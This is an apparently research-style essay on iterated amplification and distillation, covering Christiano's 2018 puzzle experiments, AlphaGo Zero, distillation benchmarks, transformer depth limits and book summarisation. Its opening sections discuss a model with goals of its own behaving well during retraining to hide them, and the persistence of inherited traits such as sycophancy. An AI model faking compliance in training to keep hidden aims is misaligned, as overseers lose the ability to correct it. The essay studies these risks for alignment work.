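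The developer could instead train a frontier model in the usual way and then retrain it. This keeps the model's abilities, but also any aims it has picked up. If the model already pursues goals of its own, it may behave well during retraining to protect them, and the retraining will seem to have worked. Kokotajlo concluded that competitive schemes would have to deliberately create misaligned systems and then try to fix them.

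He softened this claim after other researchers replied. The dilemma doesn't arise if the frontier model isn't an agent (a system that chooses actions to reach goals), and a network that only learns to predict the next word might not be one. In a later update, he wrote that pretrained language models were probably neither agents nor aware of their situation, and that he had been too doubtful about this.

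But the update is about pretrained models, which developers now train further with reinforcement learning. A model trained on outcome rewards to finish long tasks with tools is much closer to the kind of agent that worried him. In 2026, an amplification project can start from the pretrained model and give up the gains from reinforcement learning, or start from the finished model and risk inheriting its aims.

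Repeated training might also strengthen an inherited aim. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models a trait such as sycophancy or contempt for people, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. When they restarted from the original model each round and used ordinary supervised training, the trait usually faded or stayed about as strong. It grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials with free-form documents. It grew reliably when they instead continued training the same model from round to round and trained it to prefer its predecessor's answers.

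Copying therefore seems unlikely to strengthen an inherited aim, but it may not remove it. With enough data, one trait lasted at least 20 rounds. The results are less reassuring for approval-based amplification in a single run, which also keeps the same weights and trains on preferences. These traits were also visible in the models' answers, whereas Kokotajlo feared aims that a model would hide.

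### Is language enough?

Hubinger responded to the dilemma by arguing that amplification relies on language modelling alone being enough to produce a competitive system, which he thought was probably true. He argued that text contains enough structure to teach all the high-level thinking a developer could want, and that the first highly advanced system may mainly be useful for designing the second, which is work that language can teach. If a fixed collection of text wasn't enough, the developer could select the most useful examples during training without adding a full reinforcement learning objective. He also saw a safety benefit in knowing which model would score perfectly, which for imitative amplification is HCH.

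Christiano doubted that a model could become competitive just by learning to predict existing text or human demonstrations. He had no strong view on whether it would also need images or physical control. But he didn't think amplification required such prediction to be enough, since a developer could add whatever other objectives were needed.

Christiano's doubt about the objective has held up well. Frontier models work mostly in text and code, as Hubinger expected, but their developers also rely heavily on outcome reward. Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026) made a small direct comparison in *Muted Distillation*. They used a teacher with 397 billion parameters and trained a model with 4 billion to answer questions from about 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins (OfficeQA Pro) and to carry out requests from Excel help forums (SpreadsheetBench). The table gives the percentage of tasks solved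 and the number of tokens written per task, in thousands.

| Model | OfficeQA Pro | Tokens | SpreadsheetBench | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before this training | 13.2 | 24.4 | 30.9 | 14.8 |
| Imitating the teacher's attempts | 30.1 | 30.7 | 49.8 | 24.8 |
| Outcome reward, no teacher | 42.4 | 13.3 | 57.7 | 35.3 |
| Standard on-policy distillation | 35.0 | 36.0 | 55.5 | 19.5 |
| Muted distillation | 37.7 | 15.6 | 60.3 | 9.1 |
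| Teacher | 50.9 | 19.9 | 77.3 | 8.6 |

Outcome reward beat imitation by 12 points on one benchmark and 8 on the other, although both methods trained the model entirely on text. This suggests that a distilled model limited to imitation would struggle on tasks that a program can check. It isn't a full test of Hubinger's claim, because copying attempts at a few hundred tasks is much narrower than language modelling at full scale. If the developer adds outcome reward to close the gap, HCH is no longer the model that scores perfectly, and the developer loses the safety benefit Hubinger wanted.

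### Joint training

Christiano's alternative was to train an agent together with a question-answerer that has all the agent's knowledge. Every update would affect both. The overseer could then use the question-answerer to judge the agent's actions.

He thought that adding the question-answerer after the agent had finished training would work badly. The question-answerer couldn't draw on the patterns the agent had learned from its main objective, so it would be "dumber than the policy" that chose the agent's actions. An overseer who relied on it couldn't reward the agent properly or recognise catastrophic actions.

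For example, suppose an agent trained on millions of simulated days of a city's tram traffic learns that holding trams at one junction in wet weather prevents delays everywhere else. The developer then fine-tunes a copy to answer questions, using 10,000 answers from engineers who have never noticed this. When H asks whether holding the trams is sensible, the copy says no, as the engineers would, and H penalises a good decision. H could also approve a bad decision because the engineers didn't know enough to object. With joint training, the model learns to answer questions while it is learning about the junction, so it is more likely to use what it learns in its answers.

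The obvious worry is that training a model to answer questions as well as do its main task would take too much extra compute. One commenter asked whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft, would have been nearly as good if it had also learned to answer questions. Christiano thought it probably would, if the developers were careful, but said that only experiments could settle it. A network only slightly larger than one that just played would have to be able to do both jobs, and joint training would have to find it in only slightly more time. He called the existence of such a network a key premise of the whole project, and thought it reasonably likely because the model only has to report what it has already learned. If the network were 5% larger and needed 10% more updates, training would take about 1.16 times as much compute.

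Language models have made this premise more plausible, since a single network now both takes actions and answers questions. But the model may still not use everything it learned from outcome reward when it answers questions.

Some developers now train different abilities separately and combine them afterwards. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one expert model for reasoning and tool use and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation. A student model attempts tasks of both kinds and learns to match the relevant expert's next-token probabilities. An amplified system could perhaps serve as one of the teachers, alongside an expert trained on outcomes. The student would then learn the outcome-trained expert's skills without starting from its weights, but might still copy that expert's aims.

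### What the network lost in Go

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind built in 2017, gives an unusually clear measurement of what distillation loses. It learned through a loop that researchers call expert iteration, in which a slow search improves on a network's choices and the network learns to copy the search. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain, the network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the winner, v. For each move in training, the search ran 1,600 simulations guided by the network and produced better move probabilities, π. The network, with parameters θ, then trained on π and on the game's actual result, z, by minimising

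$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term of the loss penalises wrong forecasts, the second penalises differences from the search, and the third discourages large parameters. Each improved network made the next search stronger. The search corresponds to the amplified system and the network to the distilled model.

After 40 days and 29 million games, the program was rated 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, while the network alone was rated 3,055. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The 2,130-point gap implies that the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

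Still, the network had learned a lot from the searches. It started from random play and finished 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015. AlphaGo Fan ran its search on 176 graphics processors, while the network played its most probable move without searching. The gap between the network and the full program remained large because each improvement in the network also improved the search.

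A larger network can't always close such a gap. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) describes similar programs that played the board game Hex. More training could replace some of the search at low levels of play, but programs close to perfect play needed more search however much training they had.

Silver and colleagues also found that a network trained to predict human experts' moves played worse than AlphaGo Zero, which learned from outcomes. The network trained on expert moves predicted professional moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to learn.

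### How much distillation keeps now

Newer methods can lose much less. In on-policy distillation, the student makes its own attempts and the teacher scores every token. The score for a token is

$$A = \log \frac{p_T}{p_S}$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give the token after reading the task and the text so far. A positive score makes the token more likely in future. The student therefore gets feedback on its own mistakes, which it wouldn't get from copying finished examples.

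Standard on-policy distillation made Zhang and colleagues' small student model write nearly 50% more on the Treasury questions, although the teacher wrote less than the student did before distillation. Given the student's unfinished reasoning, the teacher became more likely to continue with words such as "wait" and "hmm", and the student learned to do the same. Muted distillation hides the reasoning from the teacher and scores only the visible text and actions. It cut the student's output by more than half and slightly raised its score.

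The teacher also disagreed less with an action when its context included the reasoning behind it. Its average disagreement over the first few visible tokens was about 0.10 with the reasoning and 0.35 without it. Overseers in approval-based amplification might have the same weakness if they read a model's reasons before rating its actions.

With muted distillation, the 4-billion-parameter student reached about three quarters of its teacher's score on both benchmarks. A 27-billion-parameter student scored higher than the teacher on both the Treasury questions (53.9% against 50.9%) and spreadsheets (78.8% against 77.3%), and cost less than half as much to run. Its scores come from its best checkpoints, so they slightly overstate its performance. The teacher was also a single larger model, so the experiment measures how well a student can imitate such a model, not how much it could learn from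 a group of copies of itself.

*AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) had five copies of a model debate each problem, then trained a single student on the debates that reached the right answer. Over 120 experiments, students improved by 4.8% on average and performed only slightly worse than the full debate. The gains averaged 4–6% on the kind of problem they had trained on and 1–3% on other kinds. Some gains were tiny. For example, with a different way of organising the agents, a student with 8 billion parameters went from 88.17% to at most 88.53% on school mathematics. Most of the students were also smaller than the debaters, so some of the improvement may have come from learning from a larger model.

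Increasing the number of debating agents from five to 10 or 20 didn't further improve a student model with 0.6 billion parameters, and sometimes made it worse. A student with 8 billion parameters kept improving, but by smaller and smaller amounts. If this holds for amplification, extra helpers are wasted when the distilled model is too small to learn from them.

The basic round of imitative amplification trains only on the question and final answer, which may be a poor choice for language models. In a pilot study, Luo and colleagues found that training only on final answers gave limited generalisation, so they trained on the reasoning too. However, they used an answer key to choose which debates to train on, and amplification is meant for tasks without one.

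Reasoning that is the same every time is easier to distil. Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Wide, Not Deep*, had a coding agent read records of 35 to 50 past tasks and write a page or two of advice. They gave it to GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, with its reasoning switched off. The advice raised the model's success rate on household tasks in a text-based simulation from 57% to 79%, above the 71% it achieved with reasoning on. On customer service tasks for a telephone company, the advice raised its success rate from 19% to 33%, below the 45% it achieved with reasoning on. On all four benchmarks, the model wrote at most about a third as much with the advice as it did with reasoning on.

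The household advice included rules such as using the fridge when asked for a cool tomato, but telephone faults depended on each customer's line, plan and settings, so the model had to work through every case. A distilled transit planner could similarly learn to stop double-counting passengers who change trams, but it would still have to work out how each new interchange affects the other lines.

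### Whether more rounds help

Repeated distillation usually brings diminishing returns. In *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026), a small model scored 55.5% on a mathematics benchmark after ordinary fine-tuning, then 58.6%, 61.2%, 62.1% and 61.0% after successive rounds of distillation. Each round took about as many resources as the one before. *Ask to Distill* (2026) reports that a second and third round of programming practice together added only 0.44 percentage points.

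*LoOPSD* (2026) describes a procedure closer to amplification, because the teacher is a stronger version of the student. The developer makes the teacher by running some of the student's layers more than once, trains the student to match it, and then looks again for layers worth repeating in the improved student. The process stops when no repetition improves performance on validation tasks, or after a fixed number of rounds.

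*Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) has a theorem that explains why such gains can run out. Suppose a model answers a question and then revises its answer, and training teaches it to give the revised answer immediately. In the ideal case, after n rounds its first answer is as good as the original model's answer after n revisions. Let f be the chance that a revision fixes a wrong answer and b the chance that it spoils a right one. If both stay the same, accuracy after n rounds is

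$$a_n = \frac{f}{f+b} + \left(a_0 - \frac{f}{f+b}\right)(1 - f - b)^n$$

With f at 30%, b at 10% and a starting accuracy of 50%, the model's accuracy rises to 60%, 66% and 70% in the first three rounds, but never passes 75%. Also training the model to revise can improve its first answers faster, but with further revisions its accuracy still approaches the same limit.

The limit can remain even with a perfect checker. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a model practised small programming puzzles and trained on solutions that an exact interpreter had verified. It improved with each round, but the improvements didn't accelerate. In every run, the original model solved more puzzles than the trained one when both had enough attempts. Training had made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

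None of these loops included an overseer who splits questions, so they don't show that amplification would stall. In AlphaGo Zero, the same kind of loop kept working for weeks because a better network produced a better search and the rules of Go determined who had won. Amplification can keep working only if H's way of splitting and combining questions keeps adding something the model doesn't already do alone.

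### What fits in one forward pass

A model that answers immediately can also do only a limited number of steps in sequence. Most language models are transformers, a type of network that passes text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on all the text at once but needs the output of the layer before it, so the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another in a single forward pass.

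*Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) studies this limit for trees of questions in which each answer depends on the answers below it, as in working out (6 + 2) × (4 − 5). It proves that a transformer with about as many layers as the tree has levels can find the answer. One layer answers all the questions at the bottom, the next uses those answers for the questions one level up, and so on to the top. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no fixed number of layers is enough for trees of every size.

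Logarithmic depth therefore helps the finished model as well as its training. A task of 1,024 steps needs about ten layers if H repeatedly halves it, but about 1,023 if H removes one step at a time. However, the proof assumes that the transformer receives the whole tree as input, whereas the distilled model receives only the question and has to work out the subquestions too. The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist, and training might not find them.

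Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, checked what training finds, using a task much like the permutation task of 2018. The model reads a sequence of permutations of five elements and has to give their combined effect at every point. They trained networks with 6 to 24 layers and recorded the longest sequence, n, on which each depth reached 95% accuracy. The number of layers needed was close to

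$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8$$

By this formula, 12 layers can handle about 55 permutations and 24 layers about 310, so doubling the sequence length takes about five more layers. Widening the network helped far less. With six layers, doubling the width added about seven permutations.

They also prove that 32 layers are enough to tell whether two points are connected in any network of up to 128 points, and that 80 layers are enough for about 2 billion. The second figure has little practical meaning, because the method needs n³ blank tokens as working space, which is already 2 million tokens for 128 points. If another standard conjecture holds, some problems are out of reach even when the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. One is working out the output of an arbitrary logic circuit, because there may be no shortcut through a long chain of gates.

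Writing out intermediate steps avoids the limit on layers. Yehudai and colleagues show that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the question trees if it writes a number of tokens proportional to the size of the tree, but that a number proportional to the logarithm of the size isn't enough. A baseline that reasons at length can therefore work through trees too deep for a distilled model of the same size that has to answer at once. The baseline takes longer, though, because it has to write the tokens one after another.

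This disadvantage has been growing. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete without writing any reasoning. That length has doubled about once a year, while earlier work found that the length for software tasks with reasoning doubles every 182 days. At those rates, the length grows about 16-fold in two years with reasoning and about 4-fold without. The comparison is rough because the two measurements use different kinds of task, but Redwood Research attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

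A developer who wants to compete with reasoning models should therefore let the distilled model reason too, for example by training it on the amplified system's subquestions and their answers as well as the conclusion. This gives up some of the speed that distillation was supposed to provide, because a model that writes out the whole tree of subquestions has to do every step in it.

### Running the amplified system instead

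A developer could also skip the last distillation and deploy the amplified system itself, as DeepMind did when it had AlphaGo Zero use search during play. Suppose a model stands in for H, writes three subquestions and then combines the answers. That takes seven calls, four to the stand-in and three to copies of the distilled model. If each copy is amplified in the same way, the total rises to 25 calls, and a third level brings it to 79.

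Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many questions the model will answer. Villalobos and Atkinson point out that running a widely used model often costs much more over its lifetime than training it, so companies have a reason to spend more on training if it makes each answer cheaper. They estimated in 2023 that cutting the compute per answer tenfold would usually take 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Conversely, on tasks that split into easier subtasks, using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute on each answer could make up for about a hundredfold reduction in training compute.

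A city that redesigns its tram network once in a generation can easily afford 79 calls, or even 79,000, but a company that answers a million passengers' questions a day needs the distilled model. Developers might also use the amplified system for their own research while selling access to the cheaper distilled model.

The number of calls doesn't always predict the delay. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters took 21.8 seconds per question working alone, but 7.9 seconds when one agent delegated to helpers using the same model. The single agent had to reread its whole history at every turn, whereas the helpers received short prompts. Letting the agent in charge reason before it delegated added 0.6 seconds, while letting every helper reason added 6.1.

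Groups can also waste tokens by giving every agent the same background. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes replacing groups that made three or four calls with a single agent that followed the same steps in one call. This used 53.7% fewer tokens on average, mostly because the model no longer had to reread the task and earlier results for each call.

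There is also a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well for the same amount of reasoning. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares the full context C that one agent can see with the messages M that several agents pass to one another. Since the agents produce M from C, the messages can't contain more information about the correct answer Y:

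$$I(Y; C) \geq I(Y; M)$$

Here I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The inequality guarantees an advantage only to an agent that makes perfect use of everything in C. A real model may miss a crucial line in a very long document, and a transit authority's files may be too large for it to read at all. An amplified system is most likely to justify its running cost on questions about material this long, provided H can ask for the right parts.

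## Testing on tasks with known answers

In 2018 Christiano and colleagues implemented the full amplification loop and compared it with ordinary training. They chose five puzzles that a program can solve, so they had the correct answer to every question. For each puzzle, they trained one network on those answers by supervised learning and trained another by amplification without giving it the answers.

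### The five puzzles

Every puzzle has a context, such as a list of all the links in a network, and the model answers questions about the context. H can look up one fact at a time in it, and these lookups are always right. For anything else, H has to ask M. The table describes the puzzles at full size and gives the total number of queries to H during training.

| Puzzle | Question | How H splits it | Queries to H |
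|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an element end up after k applications of a rule, with k below 64? | Asks about half the applications, twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of one of 64 variables, when most definitions combine two earlier variables? | Asks for the values of those two variables, then looks up the result of combining them | 6,000 |
| Union find | In a collection of trees with 64 points in all, what label does the tree containing x have? | Asks for a point on the way to the labelled one, then asks the same question about that point | 20,000 |
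| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y along 128 one-way links between 64 points? | Asks for the first point on the route, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the total of the values of all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern such as `0**1**`? | Replaces the first wildcard with 0, then with 1, and adds the two totals | 10,000 |

H was a program written by hand for each puzzle, not a person. Christiano and colleagues still consulted it sparingly, as they would have to with a person, and trained a substitute, H′, to do most of its work.

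Four processes ran at once: recording H's decisions, training H′ on them, using H′ and M to answer many more questions, and training M on the results. H′ had to keep learning because M's replies kept changing. If the replies contradicted each other, H returned a question mark instead of a guess.

The puzzles also started small, at size 8 (for example, 8 points in a network). The size increased whenever M matched at least 85% of the answers in its training data, until it reached 64. Half of the problems were the current size, and the rest ranged from 8 up to that size. In the amplified run, the training answers came from the amplified system rather than an answer key, so the same rule would work on a task without one. However, it could also move M on to harder problems after M had learned wrong answers.

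Supervised learning needed a curriculum too. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) help explain why in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*. They study a task related to permutation powering, in which a model alternates between applying k permutations given in the question and k fixed ones that it has to learn. A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers (seven for k = 64) can represent the solution. But if every training example has the full length, a broad class of learning methods, including idealised versions of gradient descent, needs data or computation that grows exponentially with k. If training also includes shorter examples, either before the full-length ones or mixed in with them, gradient descent can learn the task with data and computation that grow only polynomially.

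The curriculum therefore adds no extra work to amplification. If anything, it helped the baseline, which had correct answers for the easy problems too. To give the baseline a curriculum on a real task, someone would have to find and label easier versions, while H produces easier questions by splitting hard ones.

### Accuracy, computation and labels

On all five puzzles, amplification came close to supervised learning on the true answers. A third of the test problems were of the smallest size, so the overall results could have hidden failures on the large ones, but Christiano and colleagues report that the learning curves look essentially the same on the hardest problems.

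Amplification took modestly more training steps than ordinary training and about twice as much computation per question. Producing one training answer took between 3 and 10 calls to M and as many to H′, and each answer was used about ten times in training before being discarded. Christiano and colleagues reasoned that producing an answer therefore took about as long as learning from it, which doubled the computation per question.

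Their estimate looks cautious. If each answer takes 6 to 20 calls and is used ten times, the overhead formula, 1 + k/(3r), gives between 1.2 and 1.67, assuming that H′ takes as much compute to run as M. The extra training steps multiply this overhead, so 20% more steps would raise an overhead of 2 to 2.4. A second machine produced the answers while the first one trained, so the two methods took the same wall-clock time.

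The main difference was how much outside input each method needed. Supervised learning used tens of millions of labelled examples, while iterated amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to H. At a minute each, 24,000 queries would take one person 400 hours. At the same rate, ten million labels would take more than 80 working years, even if people could produce them.

Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to require many more queries, since H′ might need to be a good language model to imitate a person. The puzzles give little evidence of how many more, because splitting a wildcard pattern follows one fixed rule, while a transit planner might split two similar questions in quite different ways.

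### How accuracy changed with depth

For permutation powering, Christiano and colleagues also plotted accuracy separately for each level of decomposition. The amplified system soon answered almost every question about exponents of 2 and 3 correctly, because H can answer those with lookups alone. Accuracy then rose for exponents of 4 to 7, then for each higher range in turn, up to 32–63.

Accuracy fell slightly at two points in every level. M was less accurate than the amplified system it was copying. The amplified system was less accurate than M had been on questions one level easier, because it needed two correct answers from M.

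These losses didn't ruin the final model, probably because M trained on all the levels at once. As M improved on small exponents, the amplified system produced better answers for larger ones, and these replaced the earlier answers. A developer who trained each level once and then froze it would keep any errors left in it. Accuracy also dropped each time the curriculum introduced larger permutations, then recovered.

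### Which puzzles test logarithmic depth

Permutation powering and wildcard search are the clearest tests of logarithmic depth, because every split halves the problem. The largest exponents take five levels of splitting, and a pattern with six wildcards, which matches 64 strings, takes six.

Sequential assignments need few levels of decomposition only because of how Christiano and colleagues generated them. Each definition refers to variables drawn at random from all the earlier ones. On average, these are about halfway back to the start of the list, so the number of levels grows roughly with the logarithm of the list's length. If each variable depended on the one just before it, the same decomposition would need dozens of levels for a list of 64.

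In union find, H asks M for any point on the way to the label, and the speed depends on which point M returns. A point halfway along halves the remaining distance, while a neighbouring point removes only one step. The difference mattered little here because the 64 points formed eight trees averaging eight points each.

In the shortest-path task, H shortens the problem by one step at a time, and the decomposition is shallow only because the network is small. About two links leave each point, so the number of points within reach roughly doubles with every step, and six doublings cover 64 points. To find the first point on a route, H asks M the same question again instead of a smaller one, compares the reply with another suggestion or a random neighbour, and uses M's estimates of distance to choose between them. M learns by improving its own earlier answers, much as a game-playing program does.

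The experiment provides little evidence about how training time grows with depth. The curriculum increased the size of the permutations from 8 elements to 64, but the exponents ranged from 2 to 63 throughout. Wildcard patterns likewise had between one and six wildcards at every size. The results are consistent with the claim that a few levels of halving add little training time, but they don't show whether that overhead grows with the logarithm of the task's size or much faster after ten or twenty levels.

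### What the comparison leaves open

In these first experiments, a program broke down the tasks and always asked the right subquestion. The results therefore don't show whether people could break down interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn to imitate people's less orderly decisions. OpenAI left people out to avoid complications and planned to include them later.

Christiano and colleagues also trained a separate model for each puzzle, as Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) point out in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. A question about a shortest path led only to more questions about paths, whereas a question about a tram network leads to questions about wages, geology and commuting habits, which a single model has to learn to answer.

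The networks were small, with six layers to process the context and three more to answer the questions, and were trained for 100,000 to 200,000 batches. They started from random weights, so the result doesn't show how amplification affects a model that has already learned a great deal from earlier training.

The baseline had an advantage over any real rival because it trained on correct answers, which nobody has for the tasks amplification is meant for. Coming close to it is therefore more impressive than beating a model trained on unreliable human ratings would have been. But unlike a rival in 2026, the baseline had to answer immediately, without reasoning in writing. It also wasn't given the decompositions, which might have helped it too.

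### Replications and close relatives

No one appears to have published a replication of the full experiment. In July 2019, Evans and colleagues called the original the only paper to have implemented the method, and proposed three follow-up projects that they were not working on themselves. The code is public, and the LessWrong post *usable implementation of ida available* offers a modified version that needs almost no setup. Trials with that version made H fail some of the time, and a very small model on easy puzzles became more reliable than the amplified system that taught it. That project ended before it reached the original scale.

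Later experiments have tested parts of the idea. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) removed the overseer. They trained a 14-million-parameter network to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written backwards to make the task easier. The network then answered 50,000 sums that were one digit longer, trained on its own answers, and repeated the process. It reached almost perfect accuracy on 100-digit numbers without being given any more correct answers.

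This worked because the network could already do sums slightly longer than those it had practised. But adding one digit per round is a form of peeling, so going from 16 digits to 100 took 84 rounds of 1,500 updates. That is 126,000 updates, compared with 10,000 for the original training. An overseer who split each number in half and passed on the carry could get from 16 digits to 128 in three levels. For multiplication and finding paths through mazes, the network's errors built up until learning failed, unless Lee and colleagues filtered its answers, for example by majority vote. In some cases, filtering made progress speed up from round to round.

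*Simplify, Agree, Distill* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the 2018 comparison because it tests training without labels against training with correct solutions. When a model is unsure of a mathematics problem, it writes easier related problems and tries each one eight times. The method keeps up to two of these problems on which at least six attempts give the same answer. The student model then attempts the original problem without seeing the easier ones. A frozen copy of the model, acting as teacher, reads the worked solutions to the easier problems and scores the student's attempt token by token.

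With extended reasoning switched off, this method raised the average score of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, from 43.6% to 66.3% on five mathematics benchmarks. Using correct solutions instead of the easier problems raised the score to 52.0%, and outcome reward raised it to 45.4%. However, the last two figures come from another team's training runs. The runs with correct solutions also stopped each practice attempt at 1,024 tokens, while Chen and colleagues allowed 4,096. When they trained another model, Gemma 4 E4B, using the same settings for both methods, the two did about equally well.

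So easier problems can sometimes replace correct solutions as a source of training signal, at least in mathematics. That supports half of the case for amplification. The other half is that an overseer can combine the answers to easier questions into a better answer to a hard one. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, since their easier problems are not steps towards solving the original problems. Showing the easier problems to the teacher didn't make it solve the original ones more often.

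### How to run the test today

A new version should vary only the depth. Permutation powering is a poor choice for this because repeating one permutation of 64 elements returns each element to its starting position within 64 applications. An exponent of 1,000 therefore mostly tests whether the model can find the remainder when 1,000 is divided by the number of applications a return takes. A sequence of different permutations avoids this problem, and sequences of 8, 64 and 1,024 permutations take 3, 6 and 10 levels of halving.

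H could split each sequence in half in one run and remove one permutation at a time in another. The main measurement would be the number of updates M needs to reach, say, 95% accuracy at each length. The questions and correct answers would be identical in both runs, so any difference would come from the decomposition. Removing one permutation at a time might take fewer updates than simple counting suggests, because a model that has learned sequences of 500 may handle 510 without further training, as Lee and colleagues' network did with longer sums.

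The network also has to be deep enough. It needs about 32 layers to answer in a single pass for a sequence of 1,024 permutations of five elements, according to the formula that Merrill and Sabharwal fitted for this task. In a shallower network, both amplification and supervised learning would probably fail, and we would learn nothing about either method.

All the models should start from the same pre-trained network. The amplified model would get lookups and decompositions but no correct answers to longer questions. At least five comparisons would be useful:

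| Compared with | What it gets | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Correct answers at every length | The cost of having no labels, as in 2018 |
| Supervised learning with decompositions | Correct answers and H's subquestions | Whether ordinary training can use the same help |
| Training on short sequences only | Correct answers to easy questions | How much H adds to what the model generalises by itself |
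| Outcome reward | Written reasoning and a check of the final answer | The gap to the strongest current method |
| The original network | Many attempts at each question | Whether training added anything that repeated attempts could not find |

Evans and colleagues suggested the comparison that includes decompositions. Without it, a good result for amplification might only show that H's subquestions contain useful information, which any training method could use.

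The comparison with repeated attempts follows *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*. It needs a task with longer answers, since five elements have only 120 possible arrangements and a model with enough attempts would guess the right one. The string-transformation puzzles in that study would be suitable, since a program can easily produce puzzles that have known solutions but are hard for the model. The study also excluded stronger models from the loop, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the loop or the stronger model caused an improvement. An amplification test has the same problem if a larger model plays H.

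Once the method works with a perfect H, the experimenter can corrupt 1% and then 5% of H's decompositions and plot accuracy at each depth again. People can then replace the program as H. Evans and colleagues proposed school mathematics for this step, using a generator that produces questions in ordinary language on algebra, probability and other topics. In 2019 the best supervised model scored 76% on questions like those in its training data and 50% on larger ones. Current language models would answer many of these questions easily, so the generator would need to produce questions that chain more steps.

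Evans and colleagues doubted that people's usual way of solving such problems would produce the most useful subquestions, and expected that experts would need training to write better ones. The labor required for amplification should include the time spent on that training as well as on writing decompositions.

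## Testing language models against outcome-trained baselines

No one appears to have published a full run of iterated amplification on a frontier language model. *SAGE-32B* (2026) describes a pipeline with a similar name, "Distillation and Amplification", but its model learns from 5 million examples produced by a larger model, not from copies of itself. The available experiments each test one part of the scheme, such as judging a long piece of work through summaries, grading steps, or training on the combined answers of several copies.

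### Summaries of whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tried decomposition on summarising novels, a task with no answer key. They trained GPT-3 to summarise books that averaged more than 100,000 words, although it could read only 2,048 tokens at once. A program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. Each level shortened the text five- to tenfold, so a tree of depth three was enough for books of hundreds of thousands of words.

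People supplied the training signal at every level. They first wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's own summaries. Reinforcement learning trained the model to write the kind they preferred. A person judging a high-level summary read only the summaries directly below it. Having people read the whole book instead would have made each training example more than 50 times as expensive.

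For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020. Each reader wrote a summary and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. The best model, with 175 billion parameters, scored 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 on just over 15%. On average, its summaries were rated far below the human ones, but clearly above those of a version trained only to imitate human summaries.

The model trained by imitation used the same decomposition tree, so the result favours learning from approval over imitation but doesn't test decomposition against training without it. Learning from approval also made better use of people's time. On single passages, a smaller model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons beat one trained on 20,000 written summaries, and people made comparisons three times as fast as they wrote summaries.

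Extra training on passages generally improved the summaries one level up, as amplification requires. But summaries of whole books scored much lower than the individual steps because errors accumulated up the tree. Training on the full tree worked only about as well as training on one branch, and the last full-tree model was worse than the one before it. Many summaries read like lists of events. The model also reported a proposal of marriage in *Pride and Prejudice* when it could see only a passage in which someone asks the heroine for her hand in a dance.

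Wu and colleagues didn't distil the tree into one model that reads a book and writes its summary, because the model would have needed a much longer context window. Current frontier models can read an entire novel at once, so developers no longer have to split the task just because of its length. The case for splitting up the judging is stronger, since people still can't read a novel for every comparison. But the judge may now know less about the book than the model does. For example, a judge who sees only the dance passage could mark a correct summary as wrong and train the model to invent a proposal.

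### Grading steps or answers

In mathematics, a developer can check the final answer automatically, so human judgment of the steps is useful only if it adds something to that check. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) measured what that judgment adds, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

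For outcome training, the model was given five worked examples, generated 96 solutions to each problem and trained on those with the right final answer. For process training, it imitated step-by-step solutions written by people. Some versions also used a reward model trained on final answers to predict whether a solution would be right. At test time, either a majority vote or the reward model chose among 96 solutions.

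| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong answers (%) | Right answers with a faulty step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| People's solutions | Vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers | Reward model | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| People's solutions | Reward model | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Reward model's scores | Reward model | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| People's solutions, then reward model's scores | Reward model | 12.7 | 3.4 |

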